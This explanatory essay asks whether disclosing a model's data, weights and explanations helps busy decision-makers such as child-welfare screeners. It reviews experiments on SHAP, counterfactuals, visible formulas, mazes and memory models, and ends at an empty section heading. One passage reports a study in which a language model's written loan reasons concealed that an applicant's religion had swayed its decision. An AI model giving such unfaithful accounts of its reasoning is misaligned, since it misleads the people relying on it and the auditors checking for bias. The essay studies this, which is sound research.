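# Whether access to an algorithm's data and logic helps busy decision-makers understand it

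## What access, explanation and understanding mean

Many organisations now give their staff the output of a computer model to help them decide about other people: a risk score for a child, a credit grade for a borrower, a warning on a patient's record. Research on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to make such outputs intelligible to the people who use them, and some laws require organisations to make a system's logic or reasons available. Researchers and lawmakers expect that people who can see how a system works will understand it and decide better. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, describe it as a core assumption of the field that users will act on explanations. Whether busy people do is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "access", "explanation" and "understanding" mean.

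In child protection, for example, teachers and other members of the community in the United States report suspected abuse to a county agency, where screeners decide whether to investigate a report ("screen in") or only record it ("screen out"). For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model uses 461 pieces of information, such as the child's age and earlier referrals, to produce a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means the agency is more likely to remove the child from home within two years. The researchers designed a panel that shows the reasons for the score. Each line names a factor and has a bar, red if the factor raised the score and blue if it lowered it.

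Suppose a caseworker in such an office has a full day's list of referrals. The next one comes from a teacher who has seen bruises on a five-year-old. The panel shows a score of 17 with ten bars beneath it. In Colorado, a team spent five to ten minutes on each case, mostly on the details of the report, and decided after a minute or two of discussion. The panel can help only if the caseworker can use it in that time.

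### From access to a better decision

Access means that a system's data, rules, weights or reasons are available to a person, whether or not that person reads them. An explanation is an account, for a human reader, of how the system works or why it gave a particular output. The caseworker has both. Either helps only if four things happen in order: the information is available, the caseworker reads it, then understands it, and the decision about the five-year-old improves as a result.

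Each step can fail even when the one before it has succeeded. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had access to hundreds of data elements on the people in a referral, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that it was hard for them to use the data systematically. The county responded by giving workers less to read, condensing the data into a single risk score.

People can also read an explanation without understanding it, often for mundane reasons. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), users of a clinical dashboard had to say which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction. Many were unsure whether to look at the explanation for that patient or at the ranking of features for the whole model. The two can differ, because a child's age may strongly affect a model's predictions in general but hardly affect the prediction for a particular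 child.

Mansi and colleagues, who interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, separate a system's output from the user's decision and from the outcome. For example, a system recommends 30 mg of penicillin (the output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (the decision), and the patient's pain eases (the outcome). An explanation that moves the doctor from 30 to 50 mg has changed the decision, but it has improved the outcome only if the patient does better as a result.

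Each step depends on the one before it, so the losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that caseworkers read the panel in half of their cases, understand it in half of those, and decide better in half of the cases they understand. Full access then improves one decision in eight. An explanation can also make a decision worse by persuading the caseworker to follow a wrong score, which researchers call overreliance.

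### What an office can disclose

Disclosure can range from a database to a sentence. The table gives an invented example of each common kind of disclosure, all for the same referral with a score of 17.

| What the office discloses | What the caseworker would see |
|---|---|
| Training data | The county's past referrals, with a note of which children the agency later removed |
| A formula with its weights | Score = 5, plus 3 for each referral this year, plus 4 if the child is under one |
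| Decision rules | "Three or more referrals this year: investigate" |
| Feature attributions | "Average score 10. Four referrals this year: +8. Child is over one: −1" |
| A counterfactual | "With one referral instead of four, the score would be 8" (for a loan officer: "with 200 more income the answer would be yes") |
| Text from a language model | "The score is high mainly because people have reported this family repeatedly" |

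A feature attribution scores how much each input raised or lowered one output. SHAP, a common method and the one used for the Colorado panel, starts from a reference such as the model's average output. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) explains that SHAP divides the difference between the reference and the prediction among the inputs, so the scores add up exactly to that difference. In the table, the scores of +8 and −1 add up to 7, the difference between the reference of 10 and the prediction of 17.

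These disclosures take very different amounts of time to read. The first version of the Colorado panel listed every factor in the model. At one second a line, 461 factors take nearly eight minutes, which is most of the time the team has for the whole case. After a participant complained, the researchers cut the default view to ten factors. Even a simple scoring system can require long explanations. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (2026) examined a clinical score for heart disease and found that nearly 77 per cent of full justifications, meaning sets of factors that together guarantee the result, contained five or more factors. Counterfactuals for the same score were short, but the Colorado screeners worried that colleagues would take a what-if display as advice on what to change in a family's life, when the model captures correlations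 and not causes.

Some useful disclosures don't explain an algorithm's logic. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, reproduces a screen that shows a score for every child in the referral and a chart of how often children with each score enter foster care within two years. A caseworker can use the chart to see what a score of 17 means, but not how the model produced it. Members of one of the Colorado teams wished they knew how the model reached the score, and they also did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

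### When the reasons do not match the computation

A formula with its weights can be the system's actual computation. Attributions and language-model text are produced separately and may not match what the system did. Researchers call an explanation faithful, or correct, if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because readers may not notice that a convincing explanation is unfaithful.

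SHAP can mislead even though its arithmetic is exact. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model small enough to check by hand, with two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. If A is yes, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is no, the output is 1.5 when B is yes and −0.5 when B is no. When both are yes, the output is 1, and A alone guarantees it.

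SHAP scores each input by how much the expected output changes when that input is revealed, averaged over the possible orders of revealing the inputs. With nothing revealed, the expected output is 0.75, the mean of the four possibilities. Revealing A first raises it to 1, a change of +0.25. Revealing B first raises it to 1.25, and revealing A afterwards lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. The two changes for A average to zero. B adds 0.5 when revealed first and nothing when revealed second, so its score is 0.25. SHAP therefore gives A no credit even though A settles the output, and gives all the credit to B, which makes no difference to it.

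One can defend SHAP on the grounds that its scores are averages, and a reader who knows this will not take zero to mean "irrelevant", but a caseworker with eight minutes is unlikely to know it. It is less clear how widespread the problem is in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's ranking of the top features with the ranking from their own logic-based alternative on eleven datasets. Average agreement ranged from 0 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the comparison treats their alternative as the standard.

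Text from a language model has a different weakness, which is that it reads so well. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide loan, hiring and admissions cases while varying one attribute at a time. In one pair of loan applications, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion reversed the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In its written reasons, the model focused on the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but described it as an insurmountable concern in one version and as minor compared with the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. It did not mention religion as a factor in either. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

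A model's explanation of its own answer can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. The explanations helped for all 18 models tested, which included members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the observers' errors. However, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. The observers were also language models with no caseload, unlike busy decision-makers.

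One can test a counterfactual by changing the input and running the system again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) did this with counterfactuals that language models wrote for their own answers, and found that the share that actually flipped the answer rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. An office can also have a language model turn SHAP scores into prose. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such prose can leave factors out or invent causes. It can also confuse readers about where the score came from. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* points out that users who credit the prediction to the chatbot are poorly placed to judge how reliable the prediction is.

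### Measures of understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers test for abilities. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) says a person understands something if they have one or more of the abilities that go with understanding it. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish comprehension (knowing that something is so) from enabledness (knowing how to do something), each of which can be shallow or deep. A caseworker who can repeat that past referrals raised the score has shallow comprehension. One who sees that four referrals from the same feuding neighbour are not four independent warnings has deeper comprehension. Being able to see the information doesn't guarantee either level of comprehension. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives the example of an object falling from a table, which anyone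 can watch, though what they understand of it depends on the physics they know.

Experiments mostly use four measures. In simulation, a person predicts what the system will output for a new case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) scores this as |m − u|, the gap between the model's output m and the user's guess u. A caseworker who guesses 12 when the model gives 17 is off by 5. Error detection means noticing that a particular output is wrong and correcting for it. Decision quality compares the person's final decision with the right answer, or with what happened later. Self-report means asking people about their own understanding. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025), people rated statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave."

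A person can pass one of these and fail another. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A curve's class depended on whether one stretch of it held a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 more classifications without feedback. Of the 51 people who saw fully accurate heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 right. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Putting a rule into words is hard, so some of those 11 may have understood the pattern better than they could describe it.

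The gap between how well people said they understood the AI and how well they predicted was clearer in the group whose heatmaps overlapped the true stretch by only 55 per cent. Their predictions were little better than chance (52.5 per cent), yet 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

People can also be good at simulating an algorithm without being good at detecting its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a formula. Those who saw a version with two inputs and visible weights were best at predicting its output. But the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and so overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who could see the weights corrected that error less than people who could not. The caseworker might likewise know that each referral adds 3 points and predict the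 17 exactly, but never ask who made the referrals. A good score on one measure is therefore little evidence of other abilities. Waterschoot and colleagues, whose test mixed simulation, counterfactual and error-detection questions, also saw value in analysing the tasks separately instead of pooling them.

### Deadlines, caseloads and attention

"Time pressure" here covers both deadlines and caseloads. A deadline is a fixed point by which a decision must be made. Zytek and colleagues give examples ranging from seconds in an aircraft emergency to minutes in child welfare screening and hours for a non-emergency medical procedure. A caseload sets no time limit on any single case, but time spent on one case leaves less for the others. If the caseworker has forty referrals and spends an extra minute on the panel for each, the panels take forty minutes, enough time for four referrals at ten minutes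 each. Under either kind of pressure, a person may settle for an answer that seems good enough (satisficing).

Scarce attention is different from scarce time, since a person with an hour to spare can still miss the line that matters. In a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added text pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared. The text directed people's attention without giving them more time. A shorter panel may therefore help a caseworker facing a deadline but not one who looks at the wrong bar.

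### Who is reading

The caseworker makes the decision, but the family affected by the decision and auditors also have a claim to see how the model works. An auditor, who may be a regulator, a supervisor or an outside researcher, checks how the system behaves across many cases.

Decision-makers and the people they decide about need to understand different things about an algorithm. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used the example of an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency piloted but never put into live use. It sorted job-seekers by their chances of finding work, and an employee was to confirm or correct every classification. An employee with many job-seekers to assess mainly needs to know whether each classification is wrong. A job-seeker can spend an evening on their own case, but may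 also want to know whether the system discriminates against people like them, which no single case can show.

Answering that question is the auditor's job, since the auditor has weeks and can run the system thousands of times. A loan officer can't detect the 3.7-point effect of religion that Arcuschin and colleagues measured from the reasons in any one loan file, however carefully they read them. The Colorado screeners similarly thought different displays suited different tasks. They found the ranking of factors across all cases too much to take in during live decisions but useful for training, and they thought the what-if view would suit supervisors who review decisions afterwards.

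## Why a busy person may not read an explanation

A caseworker who decides about a referral without looking at the ten explanatory bars on the screen may be careless, or may be using limited time sensibly. Theories of how people decide when time is short help to tell when skipping the explanation is sensible.

### Settling for good enough

Economists have often assumed that people know their options, work out the consequences of each and choose the best. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, objected that nobody has the knowledge or computing power this requires. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed a definition of rational behaviour that takes the chooser's limits into account. This idea became known as bounded rationality, which means behaving sensibly given the information and mental capacity one has.

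Each extra line of an explanation takes a busy person's time from something else, so more disclosure could make their decision worse. If they had unlimited time and attention, an office could give them all 461 factors in the Colorado model and expect the decision to improve or stay the same.

Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, described two ways of satisficing. A person can simplify the problem enough to find the best answer to the simplified version, or keep more of the real problem and look for an answer that is good enough with a reasonable amount of computation. A caseworker can do either without reading the bars. One who investigates every referral with a score above 15 has simplified the problem. One who thinks about the whole case, but stops once a teacher's report of bruises and a score of 17 seem to justify an investigation, has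 settled for a good enough answer.

People can satisfice while reading an explanation, too. If the top bar shows four earlier referrals and that sounds like a good reason, the caseworker may stop reading there. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretability Gone Bad* that bounded rationality explains why even machine-learning practitioners use interpretability tools poorly.

### Weighing the effort

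*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that overreliance is partly a choice and not just a bias. A person who receives advice can engage with the task, by doing it alone or checking the advice, or can simply rely on the advice. People weigh the effort of each strategy against its benefits, largely without noticing, and choose the one that seems more worthwhile.

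This would explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In one, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the ingredients. Checking the list took people about as much effort as making the estimate themselves, so the explanation gave them little reason to check.

A simple inequality, invented here for illustration, shows how the account works. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the added chance of catching the error by reading the explanation, L the reader's loss from a missed error, in minutes, and t the reading time. Reading pays if

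p × d × L > t

Suppose the advice is wrong in one case in ten, reading the explanation raises the chance of catching an error by 30 percentage points, and each missed error creates an hour of extra work for the caseworker. Reading then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.3 × 60 = 1.8 minutes of extra work per case, so the caseworker reads a one-minute explanation and skips a three-minute one.

| Situation | p | d | L (minutes) | Gain (minutes) | 3-minute explanation | 1-minute explanation |
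|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.8 | Unread | Read |
| Less reliable advice | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 | 5.4 | Read | Read |
| More reliable advice | 0.02 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.36 | Unread | Unread |
| Less informative explanation | 0.1 | 0.05 | 60 | 0.3 | Unread | Unread |
| Smaller loss to the reader | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 | Unread | Unread |

As a system becomes more accurate, its users have less reason to read its explanations, so they are less likely to catch the errors that remain. A backlog has a similar effect. If a queue of urgent referrals makes each minute twice as valuable as usual, the one-minute explanation is equivalent to one that ordinarily takes two minutes, and the caseworker in the starting case skips it as well. An explanation can also make errors harder to spot, as it did for people who saw the weights of the apartment-price formula. In that case d is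 negative, and the explanation isn't worth reading however short it is.

Leaving an explanation unread isn't always a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023) make a related point about reliance in general in *In Search of Verifiability*. They imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the system, and that was still the right policy even if the system turns out to have been wrong in that case. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge reliance by what the person could expect beforehand rather than by the outcome.

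### When someone else bears the loss

The inequality includes only the reader's own loss, but in child protection, lending and medicine, most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on someone else.

Suppose a needless investigation takes up ten minutes of the caseworker's time in paperwork and twenty hours of the family's time in interviews, missed work and worry. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.3, the caseworker gains 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, by reading the explanation. Including the family's 1,200 minutes raises the gain to 0.03 × 1,210, or about 36 minutes. A three-minute explanation is therefore well worth reading when the family's time counts too, but a caseworker who counts only the paperwork will skip it.

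That caseworker would read the explanation only if missing an error would lose them more than 100 minutes. An office could increase that loss by having supervisors review decisions, or by making the caseworker answer the family's appeal. Disclosing more of the algorithm doesn't increase the loss, and probably adds to the reading time.

This may be too cynical, since many caseworkers care a great deal about what happens to the family. Vasconcelos and colleagues count professional and personal stakes among the benefits of getting a decision right, and suggest that high stakes discourage people from just relying on advice, though they did not test this. The loss can also depend on the kind of error. If a missed case of abuse leads to a public inquiry but a needless investigation has no consequences for the caseworker, the caseworker has good reason to read the explanation of a low score but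 little reason to read that of a high one.

### Five experiments with mazes

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 731 online workers to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and the path ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

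The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on small ones (10 by 10). On large mazes (50 by 50), the highlighted path reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 (95 per cent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). It made no clear difference on small mazes or on medium ones, where the researchers had also predicted a reduction (0.92, interval −0.31 to 2.08). These estimates are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

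A second experiment gave the same explanation in a form that was harder to use. A new group of 170 people got the path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the highlighted path, on both medium and large mazes, and did no better than people with no explanation. Both explanations gave access to the same path, so the effort of reading it in words seems to explain the difference. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

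The other two experiments dealt with benefits. In one, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They relied less on wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents, which is roughly the effect a higher L should have. In the other, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with the suggestion alone and earning fewer with the path as well. The researchers adjusted the lower sum after each choice to find how much people would give up for the path. People gave up about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

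The experiments support the account, but under favourable conditions. Before the mazes, the team ran two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in the text. These did not seem to show a large effect, and the researchers stopped them early. They concluded that even the harder version, with five paragraphs, was too easy to skim. That is plausible, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text, but it means the positive results come from a task the researchers chose because it suited the theory. The maze explanations were also ideal, because a path that goes through a wall is plainly wrong, while a panel of SHAP scores has no such obvious sign of error.

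Simon's lecture gives another reason for caution. He argued that many decision rules besides maximising satisfaction would lead people to buy less of a good when its price rises, though economists had taken this pattern as evidence of maximising. Similarly, people may check more mazes for 50 cents because they are generally trying harder, without weighing costs against returns. Bounded rationality does not predict that people adjust their effort until the two balance exactly.

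Shortening an explanation may not be enough to get caseworkers to read it. A caseworker who weighed the panel's benefit against the time it takes would start reading it once it took less than 1.8 minutes, but one who stopped looking at it months ago may not notice that it is shorter. To weigh the benefit properly, the caseworker would also need to know p and d, which are hard to judge without having read many explanations.

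### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation can also save a busy person time by making advice quicker to check. Suppose a caseworker could check the advice from scratch in ten minutes and would catch nine errors in ten. If the advice is wrong one time in ten (p = 0.1) and following wrong advice loses 60 minutes (L = 60), checking prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 = 5.4 minutes, which is less than the ten minutes it takes. If an explanation allows the same check in two minutes, checking becomes worthwhile. If the advice is wrong three times in ten, checking prevents an average loss of 16.2 minutes, so the caseworker would check even without an explanation, and having one would save eight minutes.

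Fok and Weld argue that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare two explanations that both highlight parts of a text. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the AI answers "Ulm", a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify the answer. If the AI judges a film review to be positive, highlighted praise for the special effects is not enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was meant to save.

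Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments, covering 29 combinations of study and task, to see whether people with AI advice and explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People with explanations did better in the five combinations where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. They did not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

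The split may look cleaner than it is, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and another reader might classify some differently. Also, none of the five successes involved a professional decision about a person. The tasks were question answering, including trivia, and the mazes used by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

Feature attributions seldom let a reader verify the AI's prediction. If the AI is wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, the explanation reassures the reader. If it is right for a bad reason, a reader who notices this still has to solve the problem from the beginning. Some predictions also cannot be verified when the decision has to be made. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Similarly, a caseworker cannot confirm from the information on the screen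 that the agency will remove a child within two years.

The caseworker can still verify some of the facts behind the score. If the panel shows "four referrals this year" and links to them, it takes a minute to see that all four came from the same feuding neighbour. Such a link may be more useful for the decision than an exact statement that the referrals added 8 points.

Fok and Weld go further and argue that, for a single decision, being able to check the answer with an explanation matters more than whether the explanation is faithful to the model. The weights of a large linear model are faithful, but nobody can use them to verify a prediction by hand. A reader may still be able to check an argument that the system made up afterwards. This applies only to individual decisions, and an auditor still needs a faithful account.

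### Long cases and unclear ones

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped with hard tasks and not with easy ones. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found nearly the reverse. They had 200 participants read short biographies and decide whether each biography described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI gave its answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced that answer.

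The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong had scores from roughly 0.1 (92 per cent agreement) to roughly 0.66 (47 per cent agreement).

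On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted the AI's wrong answers less often than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted wrong answers slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make no difference to easy decisions. They suggest that people could use the highlights to check the AI only when they already had a good idea of the answer.

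The evidence for this pattern is not strong. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with wrong answers (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, highlights made no statistically significant difference in any group to how much the AI misled people.

Even so, the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their tasks are difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of effort, but it has one right answer, and anyone can recognise a path that goes through a wall. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but several answers seem plausible, and the highlighted words are not enough to tell which is right. In the inequality, a larger maze increases the effort of checking without an explanation, while an unclear biography lowers d.

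Casework involves both kinds of difficulty. A family's file may run to hundreds of pages and contain one decisive medical report, and an explanation that points to the report could save an afternoon of reading. Another file may be short but leave it unclear whether bruises came from a fall or a blow, and a bar chart of risk factors is unlikely to help with that. Zhang and colleagues think explanations of this kind are best suited to large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. They might well help a busy person there, but people usually need help most with unclear cases.

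### A simulated reader with limited memory and time

The inequality leaves out what a person does while reading. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a computer simulation of this in *Rules or Weights?*, called the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model (CoXAM), which imitates people who use either a list of weights or a decision tree to predict how an AI will classify something.

The researchers began by asking 24 students to think aloud as they did such tasks. Some multiplied each value by its weight and added up the results, at least roughly. Others ignored the numbers and noted only which values looked high and whether they counted for or against. With a decision tree, students followed the branches from the top. When asked to change a case to flip the AI's answer, some just repeated a change they had made before.

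CoXAM stores each weight, and each part of a rule, as a separate item in memory. Each use makes an item easier to recall, but this effect fades with time. If we ignore random noise and penalties for a poor match, an item's strength is the natural logarithm of the sum of 1/√t over all its past uses, where t is the number of seconds since each use. If a reader looked at a weight 25 seconds ago and again 4 seconds ago, the sum is 1/5 + 1/2 = 0.7 and the strength is about −0.36. After another 96 seconds without a look, the sum is 1/11 + 1/10, or about 0.19, and the strength falls to about −1.66. A reader whose recall threshold is −1 could remember the weight at first but not later. Trees are more vulnerable to forgetting because the reader needs to recall the factor, the cut-off and the next branch at every step.

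Time enters as a cost. The simulation allows one second to read an item and two seconds for a calculation, plus time to reach a decision. It then values each strategy as

V = U − γT

where U is the chance of success, T is the expected time in seconds and γ is the cost of a second. Suppose careful arithmetic is right 80 per cent of the time and takes 11 seconds, while a glance is right 75 per cent of the time and takes 5. If γ is 0.005, arithmetic is worth 0.745 and the glance 0.725. If γ is 0.02, the values are 0.58 and 0.65, and the glance wins. When Rawshan and colleagues raised γ in the simulation, it considered fewer factors and made more mistakes.

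They compared CoXAM with 340 online participants, who classified wines or mushrooms with the explanation sometimes visible and sometimes hidden. People who had learned a tree correctly predicted the AI's answer for mushrooms 78.7 per cent of the time with the tree visible and 63.9 per cent with it hidden. For people who had learned weights, hiding them made no significant difference. Across 12 conditions, CoXAM's average accuracy correlated with the participants' at 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. When people had to flip the AI's answer, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points.

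The researchers tuned CoXAM to each participant's answers, so these figures measure how well it describes people it has already seen. It usually described them better than simpler models, though for mushrooms with a tree, a plain decision tree did better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The participants were also a select group, since another 300 people had failed a simple comprehension check.

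According to CoXAM, people who had learned decision trees repeated an earlier change in about 43 per cent of the trials where they had to flip the answer. This strategy was the least accurate, but it was quick. It looks like satisficing, but in CoXAM it results from optimising the trade-off between accuracy and time, which is closer to Vasconcelos and colleagues' account than to Simon's.

None of the participants faced a deadline, so the researchers inferred how much each second mattered to them from their answers and did not vary it in the experiment. The participants' whole task was to work out what the AI would do, which made the explanation worth reading. A caseworker already has the score and has to decide about a child, so they have much less reason to look at a panel that only helps them predict the score.

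## Tests of what people understand when shown a model's workings

In comprehension tests, researchers pay people to read an explanation on a screen, give them time to study it, and measure what they can then do. These tests therefore don't measure whether a busy person would bother to read the explanation.

### Apartment prices with the formula on show

The apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is by far the largest of these tests, with 3,800 participants. In four experiments, online workers with no special knowledge of property used a model to help them estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before they collected any data.

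The researchers showed some people a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. They showed others a model that used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, about half could see the model's weights and the rest saw only the resulting price. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same price, to the nearest $100,000, for every apartment but one. Differences in what people did therefore came from the presentation rather than the quality of the advice.

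In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model, which required two multiplications and a subtraction, were best at predicting it. People who saw all eight weights, which required eight multiplications, were the worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but the same pattern appeared when they repeated the experiment.

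Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy its predictions. People who saw the simple formula deviated from the model's predictions about as much as people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights (p = 0.5). Having a model of any kind helped, but less than copying its predictions would have.

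The last apartments in the series tested whether people could catch a large error. The two-feature formula is

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a normal apartment with one bedroom, one bathroom and 788 square feet, it gives $878,000. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which it gives

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

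The second apartment is smaller, but its two extra bathrooms add $700,000. Neither model factors in the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

Anyone who saw the formula could have found the fault, because it showed a very large weight on bathrooms and the apartment had too many of them. Yet people who saw the weights deviated less from the model's price than people who did not (p = 0.003). The second experiment had the same result with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in line with typical American prices.

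The harm was small compared with the differences between individuals. Judging by the published test statistics, visible weights account for about 1 per cent of the variation in how far people moved from the model's price in the first experiment, and about 3 per cent in the second. The apartment was invented and has no true price, so the test shows only who moved further from an implausible figure. Results were mixed for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model priced at $1,190,000 and which had sold for $649,000. Seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but people who saw them ended up further from the true price. People without a model did better than people with one.

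### Why the formula made the error harder to catch

One possible reason is information overload. A screen full of weights and sums may distract people from the unusual number of bathrooms. Another is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people could still see their own guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. Those who could see the weights had guessed well, so they were looking at a figure near $1.5 million. Those who could not had often guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so the figure in front of them was a more sensible price.

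Knowing the formula may also change how people judge prices. In a pilot study, people who had seen the model's two weights gave estimates closer to its prediction for an apartment, even before they saw that prediction. The researchers suspect that they had started using the model's value of $350,000 per bathroom themselves. That is a sign of learning, but it also makes it harder for people to notice when the model prices bathrooms wrongly.

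The third experiment, with 1,000 people, therefore asked for estimates of all twelve apartments before participants knew that they would see a model. It measured the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The simple visible model again had no significant advantage over the hidden eight-feature one. This time, though, visible weights did no detectable harm on the apartment with three bathrooms (p = 0.847). These people had already looked at the apartment themselves, and the number on their screen was their own estimate.

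That result fits both explanations, so the researchers ran a fourth experiment with 800 people to distinguish between them. They no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half the participants also saw a red message on the odd apartments, pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account.

Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the error less, so anchoring on their own guess cannot fully explain the result. With the message, the difference disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant for an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.101). The numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms had been on the screen all along, so the result fits the idea that the weights had distracted people from them.

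The evidence for overload is indirect. Nobody recorded what people looked at, and some may have lowered their estimates simply because they saw a red prompt to reconsider. Participants in all four experiments also received a flat payment, so they earned nothing extra for catching the error.

An office that wanted to copy the warning would need a way to pick out unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this. That might work for an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, but a model that only counts referrals would not flag the feuding neighbour's four as unusual. The researchers also suggest having people make their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

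Visible weights did help the researchers themselves, who spotted the flaw by reading the formula and designed the strange apartments to exploit it. They note that this would have been much harder with a hidden model. They had plenty of time and were looking for a fault, as an auditor would be.

### Practitioners who had tools and did worse

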